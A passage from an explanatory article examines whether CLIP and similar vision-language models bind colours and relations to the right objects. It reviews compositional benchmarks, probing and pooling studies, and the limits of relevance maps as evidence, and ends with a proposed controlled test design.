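Even a clear effect of the heart would show only that CLIP links "love" to one symbol. CLIP learns symbols from captions, so there is no sharp line between learning that a heart means love and learning that captions for pictures of hearts often include the word. If CLIP has a broader concept of love, pictures of an elderly couple holding hands or a parent with a newborn should also score higher for "love" than similar pictures of strangers, and the seven of hearts should not score especially high despite its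 hearts. Sonthalia and colleagues' method could test whether replacing strangers with loved ones moves the image vector in a similar direction in photographs, paintings and cartoons.

Testing "justice" would require different pictures but the same kind of controls. If the word's relevance map highlights the scales in a courthouse statue, CLIP could be responding to the scales, the statue or the building. A picture of kitchen scales would test whether CLIP connects the word with scales of any kind. A picture of a jury without scales would test whether CLIP connects it with anything besides its usual symbol.

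## Why can a map find the right object when the score prefers the wrong caption?

A map can highlight a cube just because the text contains "cube" and the picture contains one. Choosing between "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" is harder, because both captions mention the same objects and colors. CLIP often finds the objects and still gives the wrong caption the higher score. Recent experiments suggest that CLIP's vectors, especially those for image patches, contain much of the information needed to choose correctly, but in a form the score doesn't use.

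### Captions made from the same words

Researchers usually test this with minimal pairs. The Winoground benchmark (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 items, each with two images and two captions made from the same words. In one item, the captions differ only in who kisses whom. An item counts toward the Text score if the model scores each image higher with its own caption than with the other one. It counts toward the Image score if the model scores each caption higher with its own image, and toward the Group score if it meets both conditions.

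ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) uses one image and two or more captions per item. A typical relation item pairs an image of a grazing horse with the captions "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (2023), the main origin of the bag-of-words claim about CLIP. They argued that a model can match images with captions very well while ignoring word order, so contrastive training does little to make it learn the order. In tests by Koishigarina and colleagues, CLIP's ViT-B/32 version chose the right caption for 63% of the relation items and 63% of the attribute items, compared with 50% for guessing.

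The horse item also shows a flaw in these early tests. A language model could reject the wrong caption without seeing the picture, because grass doesn't eat horses. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built SugarCrepe to fix this. A language model wrote fluent, plausible wrong captions, people checked them, and a final filtering step removed items where the wording favoured one caption.

SugarCrepe still contains one such clue: some of its wrong captions are longer because they add an object or an attribute to the right caption. *BindCLIP* reports that only 35 of these pairs have captions of equal length. Adding word–patch similarities to CLIP's score raised accuracy on the whole benchmark by up to 1.81 percentage points, but the gain disappeared on pairs of equal length. The categories that swap or replace words are therefore more informative. CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels chose the right caption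 for 78.4% of all SugarCrepe items, but only 62.3% of those with swapped attributes and 66.9% of those with a replaced relation.

### One object and two

Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on rendered scenes with one or two objects in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*. CLIP could combine a colour with a shape when there was only one object, but it did much worse when a second object made binding necessary. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on the two-object test for several models, including 22.2% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 13.3% for SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2. Guessing would give 25%.

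Koishigarina and colleagues criticize this kind of test because its captions describe only one of the two objects. If the picture shows a yellow sphere and a red cube, "yellow cube" mentions a feature of each, while the correct "yellow sphere" leaves out the cube. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions for the whole scene, so it may prefer the caption that covers more of it.

This could explain scores below chance, but the choice is still wrong because the picture contains no yellow cube. When Koishigarina and colleagues gave CLIP full captions, its accuracy was close to chance. This fairer test suggests that CLIP mostly can't tell the captions apart, rather than systematically scoring the wrong combination higher.

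### Why Winoground scores fall below chance

CLIP's Group score on Winoground is also below chance, and *Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) explains why. The table shows some of the paper's results alongside the values random scores would give.

| Model | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0% | 11.3% | 9.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.3% | 10.5% | 7.3% |
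| SigLIP-SO400M | 37.3% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| Random scores | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |

Suppose the first image scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.29 with the other, while the second scores 0.25 with its own and 0.24 with the other. Each image scores higher with its own caption, so the item passes Text. But the second caption scores 0.29 with the first image and only 0.25 with its own, so the item fails Image and Group. The first image matches both captions better, perhaps because it shows the shared content more clearly.

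Anudeep and Poddar separate this offset from the part of the scores that depends on the pairing. If s_ij is the score of image i with caption j, the correct pairing wins overall when

s_00 + s_11 − s_01 − s_10 > 0

This is the same kind of four-term difference that second-order attributions start from, with the other image and caption as the references. With CLIP ViT-B/32, it was positive, favoring the correct pairing, for 64.5% of items, compared with 50% for guessing. In 60% of the items that failed the Image score, the difference was positive but smaller than the offset.

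They also remove the offset from the scores. For each item, they average the two caption vectors and subtract from each image vector the part that lies along that average. The average is perpendicular to the difference between the caption vectors, so each image still prefers the same caption as before. They prove that the Group score then equals the original Text score, so the Group score rises from 9% to 31% for CLIP ViT-B/32. The correction has to use the two captions being compared, since removing the average of an unrelated pair lowered the Group score to 7%.

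In the remaining 69% of items, including the kissing item, the wrong caption scores higher for at least one image, and no correction that preserves these rankings can help. The Text score of 31% is only slightly above the 25% expected by chance. Results vary more between models on ColorSwap, which tests whether a model links colours to the right objects. The ColorSwap Text score is about 36% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 67% for SigLIP-SO400M, so the failure to bind colours is less severe in some newer models.

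### Do the parts fail, or the combination?

A model can reject a correct caption because it misses something the caption mentions, even if it has no trouble combining the things mentioned. In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) used photographs with detailed annotations to try to separate errors in recognizing things from errors in combining them.

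The method starts with a caption that contains several parts, such as a dark brown sofa in a living room. Each part gets a wrong caption that changes only that part, for example by replacing the sofa with a chair. The model passes the joint test if it scores the original caption higher than every altered one. A separate test checks each part with short captions, such as "There is a sofa in the image" against the same sentence with "chair", and the model passes only if it gets every part right. The gap is the success rate on the separate test minus the success rate on the joint test.

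| Caption contains | OpenCLIP | SigLIP 2 | NegCLIP | CE-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, attributes and relations | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 | −5.7 |
| Objects and attributes | 2.4 | 12.7 | −2.7 | −20.3 |
| Objects and relations | 17.6 | 8.6 | 5.5 | −5.0 |

The values are percentage points. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, while NegCLIP and CE-CLIP received extra training with wrong captions. Most gaps are positive, which means the models usually do worse with full captions than with their parts, but the gap varies widely between models and kinds of caption. CE-CLIP did better with full captions.

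Errors on single parts also add up. A model that recognised each part of a five-part caption correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 59% of the time. Gandhi and colleagues found that performance on each kind of part fell mainly when the caption contained more parts of that kind. In captions with all three kinds, each additional attribute lowered OpenCLIP's success at rejecting altered attributes by 3.3 percentage points, while each additional object raised it by 1.8.

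However, this gap doesn't measure the kind of binding that the cube and sphere captions test. Gandhi and colleagues choose replacement words that don't appear in the photograph's annotations. If "white" replaces "dark brown", the picture usually shows nothing white, so a bag-of-words scorer could reject the altered caption. The results show that long captions are hard for several reasons, but not how much harder swapping two attributes would make them.

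### Binding within each encoder

Koishigarina and colleagues asked whether CLIP's vectors contain the right combinations even though its scores don't distinguish them from wrong ones. They used linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of a vector's entries. For each shape, they trained one probe on image vectors and another on text vectors to predict the colour of that shape in a scene with two objects. They left CLIP unchanged and tested the probes on scenes with combinations that were not in the training data.

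On CLEVR scenes with eight colours, the probes predicted the right colour for 96% of images and 100% of texts. With photorealistic animals, the accuracies were 95% and 100%. As the number of objects in the CLEVR scenes rose to ten, accuracy for images fell from about 90% to about 60%, but accuracy for texts stayed above 80%.

Koishigarina and colleagues compare the CLEVR results with a chance level of 12%, which is too low for a test of binding. A probe that knew which colours were in the scene, but not which object had which, could guess between two. It would be right half the time when the colours differed and always when they were the same. With colours drawn evenly from eight, that gives

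(7/8) × 1/2 + (1/8) × 1 = 56%

Their control experiment is a better comparison. They trained new encoders of the same design, from random weights, only to list the colours present, then applied the same probes, which reached 66% accuracy for images and 85% for texts. The image result supports their conclusion well, because 96% is far above the control's 66%. The text result supports it less, because a text encoder that was never trained on which colour goes with which object still kept most of that information.

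The score can miss the right combinations even when both encoders contain them, as an invented example with two-entry vectors shows. Suppose that swapping the colours changes only the first entry of the image vector and only the second entry of the text vector. Each encoder distinguishes the two scenes perfectly, but the dot product multiplies first entries with first entries and second with second, so it never multiplies one change by the other, and both captions get the same score.

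A linear transformation of the text vectors could move their change into the first entry, and Koishigarina and colleagues' remedy works this way. They multiply each text vector by a learned matrix A, so the score becomes

F_I · (A F_T)

The matrix has about 590,000 entries for ViT-L/14, and training it leaves both encoders unchanged. On unseen combinations in CLEVR, it raised the accuracy of choosing the correct caption over the swapped one from 58% to 95%. The transformation also raised the cosine similarity between the image and text probes' weights from 0.20 to 0.75.

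The gains on photographs were smaller. With ViT-B/32, the matrix raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions from 62% to 74%, and on ARO's relations from 63% to 82%. Koishigarina and colleagues trained the matrix for these tests with shuffled captions as wrong answers, so it could have partly learned to recognize shuffled text. A version trained without them reached 69% on SugarCrepe's swaps but only 59% on ARO's relations. At least half of the improvement on SugarCrepe's swaps therefore didn't depend on the shuffled captions. Much of the improvement on ARO may have come from the captions' wording.

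### Objects as parts of a sum

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects is close to the sum of one vector per object. For the animal pictures, such sums explained up to 84% of the variation in image vectors, compared with 71% for sums of separate vectors for colours and animals. For texts, the figures were 92% and 84%.

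The object vectors also behaved like components of the scene vectors. On CLEVR, the researchers could subtract one object's vector from a scene vector, add another's, and get a result that matched the edited scene. For images, removing the object vectors from the scene vectors reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying objects from 96% to 1%. Removing only the separate concept vectors left that accuracy at 85%, although a probe could then hardly identify the concepts.

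Phrase maps are nearly additive, as noted earlier, but CLIP's object vectors also contain some information specific to each combination. A probe can use this information to tell apart scenes with swapped colours.

But the extra part doesn't seem to follow a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from the list of colours and shapes in each object. For scenes made only of unseen objects, the predicted vectors usually contained the right concepts, with accuracy above 80% once the training data covered more than 30% of the possible objects. But accuracy at identifying the objects themselves never exceeded 20% for image vectors. CLIP appears to represent each combination in its own way. If the image and text encoders each do this differently, their vectors for a red cube will match on "red" and "cube" but not on the combination.

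To test whether this is a limit of the design, Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on lists of artificial objects. With 400 possible objects, models trained on about half of the objects reliably recognised unseen combinations. With 2,500 or more, training on about 30% was enough. The successful models seemed to multiply concept values as well as add them. A toy version with single numbers shows why multiplication helps. Let red be 1, blue 2, cube 3 and sphere 5.

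| Scene | Sum of all values | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube and blue sphere | 11 | 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 |
| Blue cube and red sphere | 11 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11 |

The two scenes have the same sum but different products. These experiments used artificial data that covered the possible objects far more evenly than web captions do. They show that a model with two separate encoders can learn to bind, but they don't show that more web data would teach it to.

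### Could one vector ever be enough?

Kang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from geometry. They set out four conditions for an ideal model that represents each image and text as a vector of length 1 and compares them by cosine:

- *Categories*: a picture scores higher with the name of something it contains than with the name of something absent, and pictures of the same object with different attributes are more similar than pictures of different objects.
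- *Attributes*: a picture of a red object is closer to "red" than a picture of the same object in another colour, and swapping the attributes of two objects changes the vector.
- *Space*: moving an object, or changing how two objects relate, changes the vector, and scenes with the same arrangement are more similar than scenes with different ones.
- *Negation*: a text and its negation are less similar than other pairs, and an image scores lower with the negation of what it shows than with another text.

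They argue that a space that meets the first condition can't meet any of the others. For attributes, the argument has two steps. They first look for the vector of a scene with objects x and y that is as close as possible to the vectors for x and y and as far as possible from the rest. If all the object vectors roughly cancel out, the best choice is

i(x, y) = (i(x) + i(y)) / ‖i(x) + i(y)‖

They then assume that giving object x the attribute a adds a small step in the direction of the text vector for a:

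i(x with a) = (1 − δ) i(x) + p t(a)

Here δ is a small number and p is the size of the step. For attributes that suit both objects equally well, p is the same for x and y. A red cube with a blue sphere then adds up to the same vector as a blue cube with a red sphere, so the second condition fails.

The conclusion depends heavily on these assumptions. The first condition only requires some scores to be higher than others, and with a finite set of scenes, many different vectors can satisfy it. If we move the vectors for a scene and its swapped version by small enough amounts in different directions, all the required inequalities still hold, and the two scenes now have different vectors. The proof reaches its contradiction by assuming that each vector is the best one under one particular objective and that attributes have a purely additive effect.

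The experiments also conflict with the stronger claims in *Is CLIP ideal?*. Kang and colleagues write that merely re-projecting CLIP's vectors would not give them the missing properties, but Koishigarina and colleagues re-project them with a matrix that binds colours well on CLEVR. Uselis and colleagues trained models that recognised both concepts and objects with one vector per input. The geometric argument explains well why binding is difficult in a mostly additive space, but it doesn't show that binding is impossible.

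### What pooling hides

CLIP summarises the whole picture in one vector before comparing it with any caption. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) tests how much this summary loses. Each artificial picture contains one small target, such as a red circle, among 10 to 50 other objects, some of which share its colour and others its shape. A classifier has to predict the target's colour and shape.

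For each picture, they also made versions in which they swapped the target's colour or shape with another object's. The number of objects with each colour and shape stays the same, so counting features can't reveal the swap. The classifier gets credit only if it answers correctly both before and after the swap.

They compared several ways of reading the same unchanged encoder. The "foveated" method, named after the part of the eye with the sharpest vision, learns which patches to weight most heavily before averaging them. It receives no information about where the target is. For an upper limit, they averaged only the patches in the target's region. The main results are for SigLIP, but the appendix includes CLIP's ViT-L/14 version at 336 pixels:

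| What the classifier receives | Target alone | Target among other objects | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's summary vector | 96.9% | 8.7% | 4.2% |
| Average of all patches | 45.9% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Patches weighted by the foveated method | 97.2% | 99.2% | 17.7% |
| Patches from the target's region | 100.0% | 99.8% | 31.3% |
| Chance | 16.7% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

The last column comes from photographs of two objects of the same kind, such as a brown animal above a white one. The classifier has to answer a question about each object's colour. For this task, the question determines which patches get the most weight.

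The patches clearly contain information about the target that the classifier can hardly recover from the summary. Averaging shows why this might happen. If changing the target affects 4 of 576 patches, the average of all 576 changes only 0.7% (4/576) as much as those 4 do. Every other object also affects the average. CLIP's class token uses learned attention instead of a plain average, but it too combines many patches without information about which object a caption will mention.

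Koishigarina and colleagues found much more binding information in the summary vector, but their scenes were easier, with two fairly large objects. Their probes became less accurate as they added objects. CLIP's summary vector therefore seems able to represent a few combinations, even though the score fails to match them with the text. In a crowded scene, the vector seems to lose most combinations.

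Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured the loss in bits. They define binding information as the amount by which knowing a model's representation Z reduces the uncertainty about which objects O are present:

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

Here H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In scenes with 18 coloured shapes, naming every combination took 39.9 bits. The class token of DINOv2, an image model trained without text, provided 19.4 of them (48.5%), while the patches provided 36.8 (92.2%). For CLIP, Huang and colleagues measured only a vector that joined the class token with the average patch, so they didn't compare the class token with the patches. In a slightly different set of scenes, this vector resolved 47.7% of the uncertainty that remained once the colours and shapes were known.

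A linear probe recovered only 5.7 bits from DINOv2's class token, while a quadratic probe, which also uses products of the vector's entries, recovered 17.9 bits. For a fixed text, CLIP's score is a linear function of the normalised image vector. If that vector is organised similarly, some of its binding information would be inaccessible to any caption, even after a linear remedy.

In the study that produced the green-square map, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also looked for the cause in individual neurons of CLIP's image encoder. They found neurons that respond to several features and suggested that this overlap interferes with binding, but the overlap correlated only weakly with CLIP's errors. Overlap doesn't have to destroy information. If one neuron's output is the red signal plus the square signal, and another's is the red signal minus the square signal, adding the outputs recovers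 red and subtracting the second from the first recovers square.

### Using the pairs of words and patches

Kang and colleagues' remedy keeps the information that pooling removes. They compute the similarity between every word vector and every patch vector and give the table of similarities to a small neural network, which learns to judge whether the caption and image match. The network receives only these similarities and some fixed codes for words such as "left of", not the image or the text.

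With CLIP ViT-B/16, the version trained on photographs from COCO raised accuracy from 20.2% to 39.9% on the two-object colour test, and from 30.5% to 63.7% on What'sUp, a benchmark of spatial arrangements. Chance is 25% for both. The table of similarities therefore contains useful evidence about arrangement that CLIP's score does not reflect. But a person looking at the table would probably not see that evidence. Kang and colleagues note that the tables for right and wrong captions often look very similar, and that words tend to have low similarity with the patches that show what they name.

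*BindCLIP* tests more directly whether the pairing of words and patches matters. Its scorer uses CLIP's patch features from two layers to build a table with a matching weight for each word-patch pair. The total weight in each row and column is limited, so giving one word more of a patch's weight leaves less for the others. Both captions are in the same table and share this limited weight, and the scorer is trained to choose between them.

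The researchers tested what the pairing contributes by replacing the finished table with the product of its row and column totals. If "red" had a weight of 0.5 on the cube and "blue" had 0.5 on the sphere, every word–object pair would now get 0.25. Each word and each patch keeps its total weight, but the table no longer shows which word goes with which patch. Separate relevance maps for images and words leave out the same information.

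The change lowered accuracy by 9.49 percentage points on test items the researchers made from COCO. Accuracy fell by 4.7 to 14.3 points on each of the four spatial item types, but by at most 2.6 points on replaced objects, replaced attributes, swapped roles and negation. On ARO, it fell by 0.97 points for relations and rose by 0.88 for attributes. The pairing therefore seems to help this scorer mainly with where things are, rather than with matching adjectives to nouns.

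The full scorer was only modestly better than CLIP on the public benchmarks. It raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.2% on ARO's relations and from 78.4% to 79.2% on SugarCrepe overall. On What'sUp, it got both pictures right in 17 of 410 pairs, compared with 4 for CLIP. Reading the patches can recover some of the missing information, but a scorer still has to learn to use it.

### How the map and the score come apart

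The next table shows how CLIP could score the wrong caption higher even if its maps highlighted both objects. It gives invented contributions for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, and assumes they add up exactly to the score.

| Caption | Cube | Sphere | Background | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red cube and blue sphere" | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| "Blue cube and red sphere" | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

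Both maps are warmest on the two objects, and a reader would probably find either one convincing. The cube adds 0.02 more to the correct caption's score than to the wrong one's. But the sphere and the background together add 0.03 more to the wrong caption's score, so that caption scores 0.01 higher overall. A map shows which regions contribute most to one caption's score, but CLIP's choice depends on a small difference between two scores.

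Some maps also show information that barely reaches the score. Similarity maps are computed from the final patch vectors, which the score doesn't use. Michalkiewicz and colleagues recovered the target almost perfectly from those vectors.

A map can therefore highlight the right object even when the model completely fails to choose the right caption. The map can reveal information in the patches that the final score doesn't use to separate the captions, so the image encoder may still have registered which object was red when the model chooses the wrong one.

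## What would make a map good evidence about composition?

Even if the relevance map for "red cube" highlights the red cube in a picture, the map alone can't confirm that CLIP understands the phrase. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, most of which are easy to test with more pictures and captions.

### From a highlighted cube to an understanding of "red cube"

Suppose the picture shows a red cube beside a blue sphere. The conclusion follows only if all of these statements are true:

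1. CLIP would give similar maps for most pictures of this kind.
2. The map reflects what raised CLIP's score.
3. The cube is warm because of the whole phrase, and would not be equally warm for "cube" or "red" alone.
4. The relevance at the cube's position comes from the cube.
5. The score would be lower for a caption that gave the cube the wrong colour.

The first statement may not hold if someone chose the picture. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers can cherry-pick examples without intending to, and that a striking image can create a feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. If CLIP produced a convincing map for only 30% of pictures, a researcher who looked at 20 pictures would have a 99% chance of finding at least two convincing maps.

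The second can fail because a method's maps can be wrong about what the model relied on. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) trained 100 image classifiers, each on a pair of similar species. It assigned the labels at random and altered the images of one label, so that only the alteration could predict the label. Maps of an accurate classifier should have had nearly all their relevance inside the altered area, but no method's maps consistently did.

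A map can also be correct when it marks a region that does not contain the concept. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with what a model predicts but can still help the model predict it, for example by cancelling out noise. A white wall behind a cube is unrelated to whether the cube is red, but the wall's tint could help a model correct for reddish light. Many popular methods give relevance to such variables.

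The third statement fails if one word is enough. *Signal or noise?*, a study of models that classify heart recordings, points out that a highlighted T-wave (one part of the heartbeat's trace) could mean that its height, shape or timing mattered. A highlighted red cube is just as ambiguous. Separate maps for "red" and "cube" can narrow down the possibilities, but a model that only adds the two words would also highlight the red cube most.

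Recognising a red cube requires two features to occur together, which resembles a logical "and". In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested maps on artificial data with known logical rules. Every method they analysed missed some of the information needed for classification in at least some scenarios.

The fourth statement is doubtful because self-attention moves information around the image. Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors they use inside CLIP are not strictly tied to the input at the same position. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues saw neurons respond at positions away from the objects that seemed to trigger them. One explanation they offer is that vision transformers use background patches to collect information from elsewhere. A model could therefore bind "red" to the cube even if its map highlights the floor.

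The fifth statement is often false. On ARO's 28,748 attribute items, the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP tested in *BindCLIP* gave the higher score to the caption with the right attributes only 61.64% of the time. In the remaining 38%, a map for the right caption could still highlight the right objects.

### How many pictures are enough?

Suppose a map looks right in every one of n pictures. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this happening is pⁿ. A 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit is the value of p that solves

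pⁿ = 0.025

| Result | Lowest true success rate compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 2 successes in 2 pictures | 16% |
| 5 in 5 | 48% |
| 10 in 10 | 69% |
| 50 in 50 | 93% |

Even five successes in five don't rule out a true success rate of 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. A single failure also matters more in a small sample. Nine successes in ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 55%, while 49 in 50 are compatible with one as low as 89%.

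The same calculation applies to failures. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues count the map for "a green circle" as a success and the maps for "a green square" and "a dog behind a pot" as failures. Even if the pictures behind those two failures had been drawn at random, two failures out of two would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 84%.

These limits hold only for pictures drawn at random from a defined collection. If someone picked two pictures because their maps looked good, two successes were certain, and the calculation gives no information about the true rate. Several texts tested on one picture don't count as separate random draws either.

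Zhao and colleagues drew their 60 COCO photographs and 50 CLEVR scenes at random. The CLEVR results therefore support conclusions about CLEVR, though not about photographs. They chose the words in the COCO phrases to suit each photograph, so the phrases are not a random sample.

### What an attribution can't predict

A researcher who sees a warm red cube may expect the score to fall if the cube turns blue. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods can't justify predictions of this kind. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

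- *Complete*: the attributions of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a black image.
- *Linear*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, has both properties. Integrated Gradients, which Moeller and colleagues extended to pairs of words and patches, also has them.

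For example, suppose three models each have one feature, the redness of a cube, which ranges from 0 to 1 and has a baseline of 0. All three output 0 for a cube with no red and 0.3 for the cube in the picture, which has a redness of 0.5. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.3 in all three models. But if the cube became slightly redder, the output could rise in one model, stay level in another and fall in the third.

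Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with many features, as long as the models under consideration are flexible enough, which neural networks usually are. They consider any rule that uses a feature's attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. Its performance has a limit:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest probability of reporting a fall among models that fall. Specificity is its lowest probability of not reporting a fall among models that rise. If the sensitivity is 80%, the specificity can be at most 20%. Reporting a fall at random 80% of the time, without using the attribution, would do at least as well.

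This is a worst-case result, but the failures aren't limited to unusual models. In one family of simple polynomials, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for the model's local change in 25% to 50% of cases. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on real data. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and two other local methods performed close to random guessing on images. These tests used individual pixels and fairly small image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about objects in CLIP.

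The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, GAME or Grad-ECLIP, because these methods discard negative values and their maps don't add up to a difference in scores. Nothing guarantees their predictions either, so this is no reason to trust them more. Moeller and colleagues' table adds up to a different quantity from the one in the theorem, but they cite the theorem as a reason for caution when predicting what would happen if a feature changed.

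Some attributions are still useful despite the theorem. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Extra knowledge about a model can also help. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be computing. By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but they also derive conditions under which explanations become informative. For CLIP, for example, we know that the score is linear in the text vector.

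The simplest way around the theorem is to run the model again. To find out whether the score falls when the cube turns blue, a researcher can make the cube blue and compute the new score. Testing one particular change like this takes little computation, but searching for any change that affects the output can take a lot. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs.

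### What the maps are good for

Even if a map proves nothing about binding, it can suggest a hypothesis for other methods to test. Leavitt and Morcos accept this use, though they are critical of maps as evidence.

Maps can also expose failures. Zhao and colleagues applied Grad-ECLIP to chest X-rays with medical descriptions. The original CLIP matched the words "defined" and "lobe" with the whole lobe of the lung, while a version fine-tuned on X-rays highlighted the abnormality. The first map would give a developer good reason to test the original model before using it on X-rays. Zhao and colleagues also used Grad-ECLIP to pair phrases with image regions for further training, and report that this improved CLIP's recognition of regions.

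Some of the criticism of maps may also be too broad. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that certain well-known failures may come from the tasks chosen for the tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many failures to unstated choices and suggests a remedy for each. For example, if a result depends on the baseline, the researcher should specify the baseline, and a claim about causes needs an explicit causal model. These are good arguments against dismissing all maps, but researchers still have to test what a particular map suggests.

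It is less clear whether maps help people understand a model. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, participants predicted CLIP's choices better with maps, although practice may explain some of the gain. Leavitt and Morcos cite two earlier studies of other models where maps improved people's predictions only weakly or not at all.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they based some conclusions on a few examples and that no explanation method is completely faithful. They add that a ranking of regions may not show both which regions are necessary for the score and which are sufficient. Grad-ECLIP also doesn't connect individual words with individual regions, which they leave for future work. They think more faithful methods may change their conclusions.

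Researchers often skip the follow-up tests. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed papers about AI systems that learn to play games. They found 46 claims based on relevance maps, and only three had support from a further experiment.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some of these claims. In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a map highlighted a gap in the wall, which seemed to support the popular idea that the system had learned to aim at such gaps. But when the researchers moved or mirrored the bricks, the highlighting didn't follow the gap consistently. In another game, Amidar, the map highlighted the displayed score. Changing that number made the system play worse to varying degrees, but the maps stayed much the same, so a good test has to measure both the map and the model's behaviour.

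### A test with a red cube and a blue sphere

Atrey and colleagues recommend using a map to form a claim about what the model has learned and how it should therefore behave. For CLIP, the claim could be that the map highlights the cube for "red cube" because CLIP connects "red" with the cube. If so, CLIP should score "red cube and blue sphere" higher than "blue cube and red sphere" for an image of a red cube and a blue sphere, and the order should reverse when the objects swap colours.

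**Make the pictures.** Draw 50 layouts at random, varying the lighting, the sizes of the objects and their places in the scene. Render each layout in four versions:

| | Object on the left | Object on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Red cube | Blue sphere |
| Recoloured | Blue cube | Red sphere |
| Original, positions swapped | Blue sphere | Red cube |
| Recoloured, positions swapped | Red sphere | Blue cube |

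Rendering a new scene is better than painting over pixels, because the result still looks like an ordinary picture. The two objects should not overlap, because otherwise swapping their positions could also change which one is hidden.

The swapped positions rule out a shortcut in which a model could match the order of the colours in the caption with their order from left to right in the image. That model would choose correctly in the first two versions without connecting either colour with a shape, but it would fail in the other two.

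A good test would use both captions, each written in both orders, so that "blue sphere and red cube" also appears. Averaging the scores for the two orders would reduce the effect of word order, which may be why Zhang and colleagues found "red" matching the wrong object.

A good test would also include controls, with separate scores and maps for "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere". For each word, it would add a version of the layout that lacks the feature, such as one with a green cube in place of the red one. If the score for "red" doesn't fall when the red is removed, CLIP may not detect the colour in these scenes at all.

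It would also help to test "red sphere" on the original pictures, which contain both features but no red sphere, and "yellow cone", which matches neither object. The scores matter especially here, because *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* found that maps are poor at showing that something is missing.

Good evidence would include maps from at least two methods that work differently. These could be Grad-ECLIP with its negative values kept, since a penalty for the wrong colour would be negative, and CCI, which blocks attention to groups of patches. All the maps from one method would use the same colour scale, with zero as the neutral colour and the scores printed beside them. A pairwise attribution can then help show which words are responsible for a difference.

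**Fix the measures in advance.** For each picture I, subtract the score for the second caption from the score for the first:

m(I) = S(I, "red cube and blue sphere") − S(I, "blue cube and red sphere")

This should be positive for the original pictures and negative for the recoloured ones. A layout passes if the right caption scores higher in all four versions. If each choice were a coin toss, a layout would pass about 6% of the time.

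The measure for the maps is the same subtraction, but with the total relevance inside the two objects' outlines instead of the score. The table gives invented results for one layout.

| | Original | Recoloured |
|---|---|---|
| Score, "red cube and blue sphere" | 0.285 | 0.274 |
| Score, "blue cube and red sphere" | 0.276 | 0.281 |
| **Score difference** | 0.009 | −0.007 |
| **Relevance difference on the objects** | 0.006 | −0.005 |
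| Relevance difference elsewhere | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Both captions contain the same words, so a scorer that only adds up words would give zero for every difference. If the text encoder gave more weight to whichever colour came first, the differences might not be zero, but they would not reverse reliably when the objects swapped colours.

**A map is better evidence if the result is repeated on other models.** In *Signal or noise?*, maps from models that differed only in their random starting points had an average correlation of 0.52, although the models all performed well. A result from one version of CLIP may not hold for another.

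Each layout has eight pictures, including the four controls, and there are ten texts, so the test needs 4,000 maps across all layouts. Grad-ECLIP could compute them in a little over a minute at the speed Zhao and colleagues measured.

### Which results would count?

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Nearly every layout passes, and both methods find the relevance difference mainly on the two objects | Evidence for binding |
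| CLIP detects all four single words, but layouts pass no more often than chance | Evidence against binding in the score |
| The cube is warm for "red cube" in the original picture | Nothing about binding |
| CLIP fails on the captions and also on the single words | Nothing about binding |
| The maps for the two captions differ, but the scores don't | Nothing without further tests |

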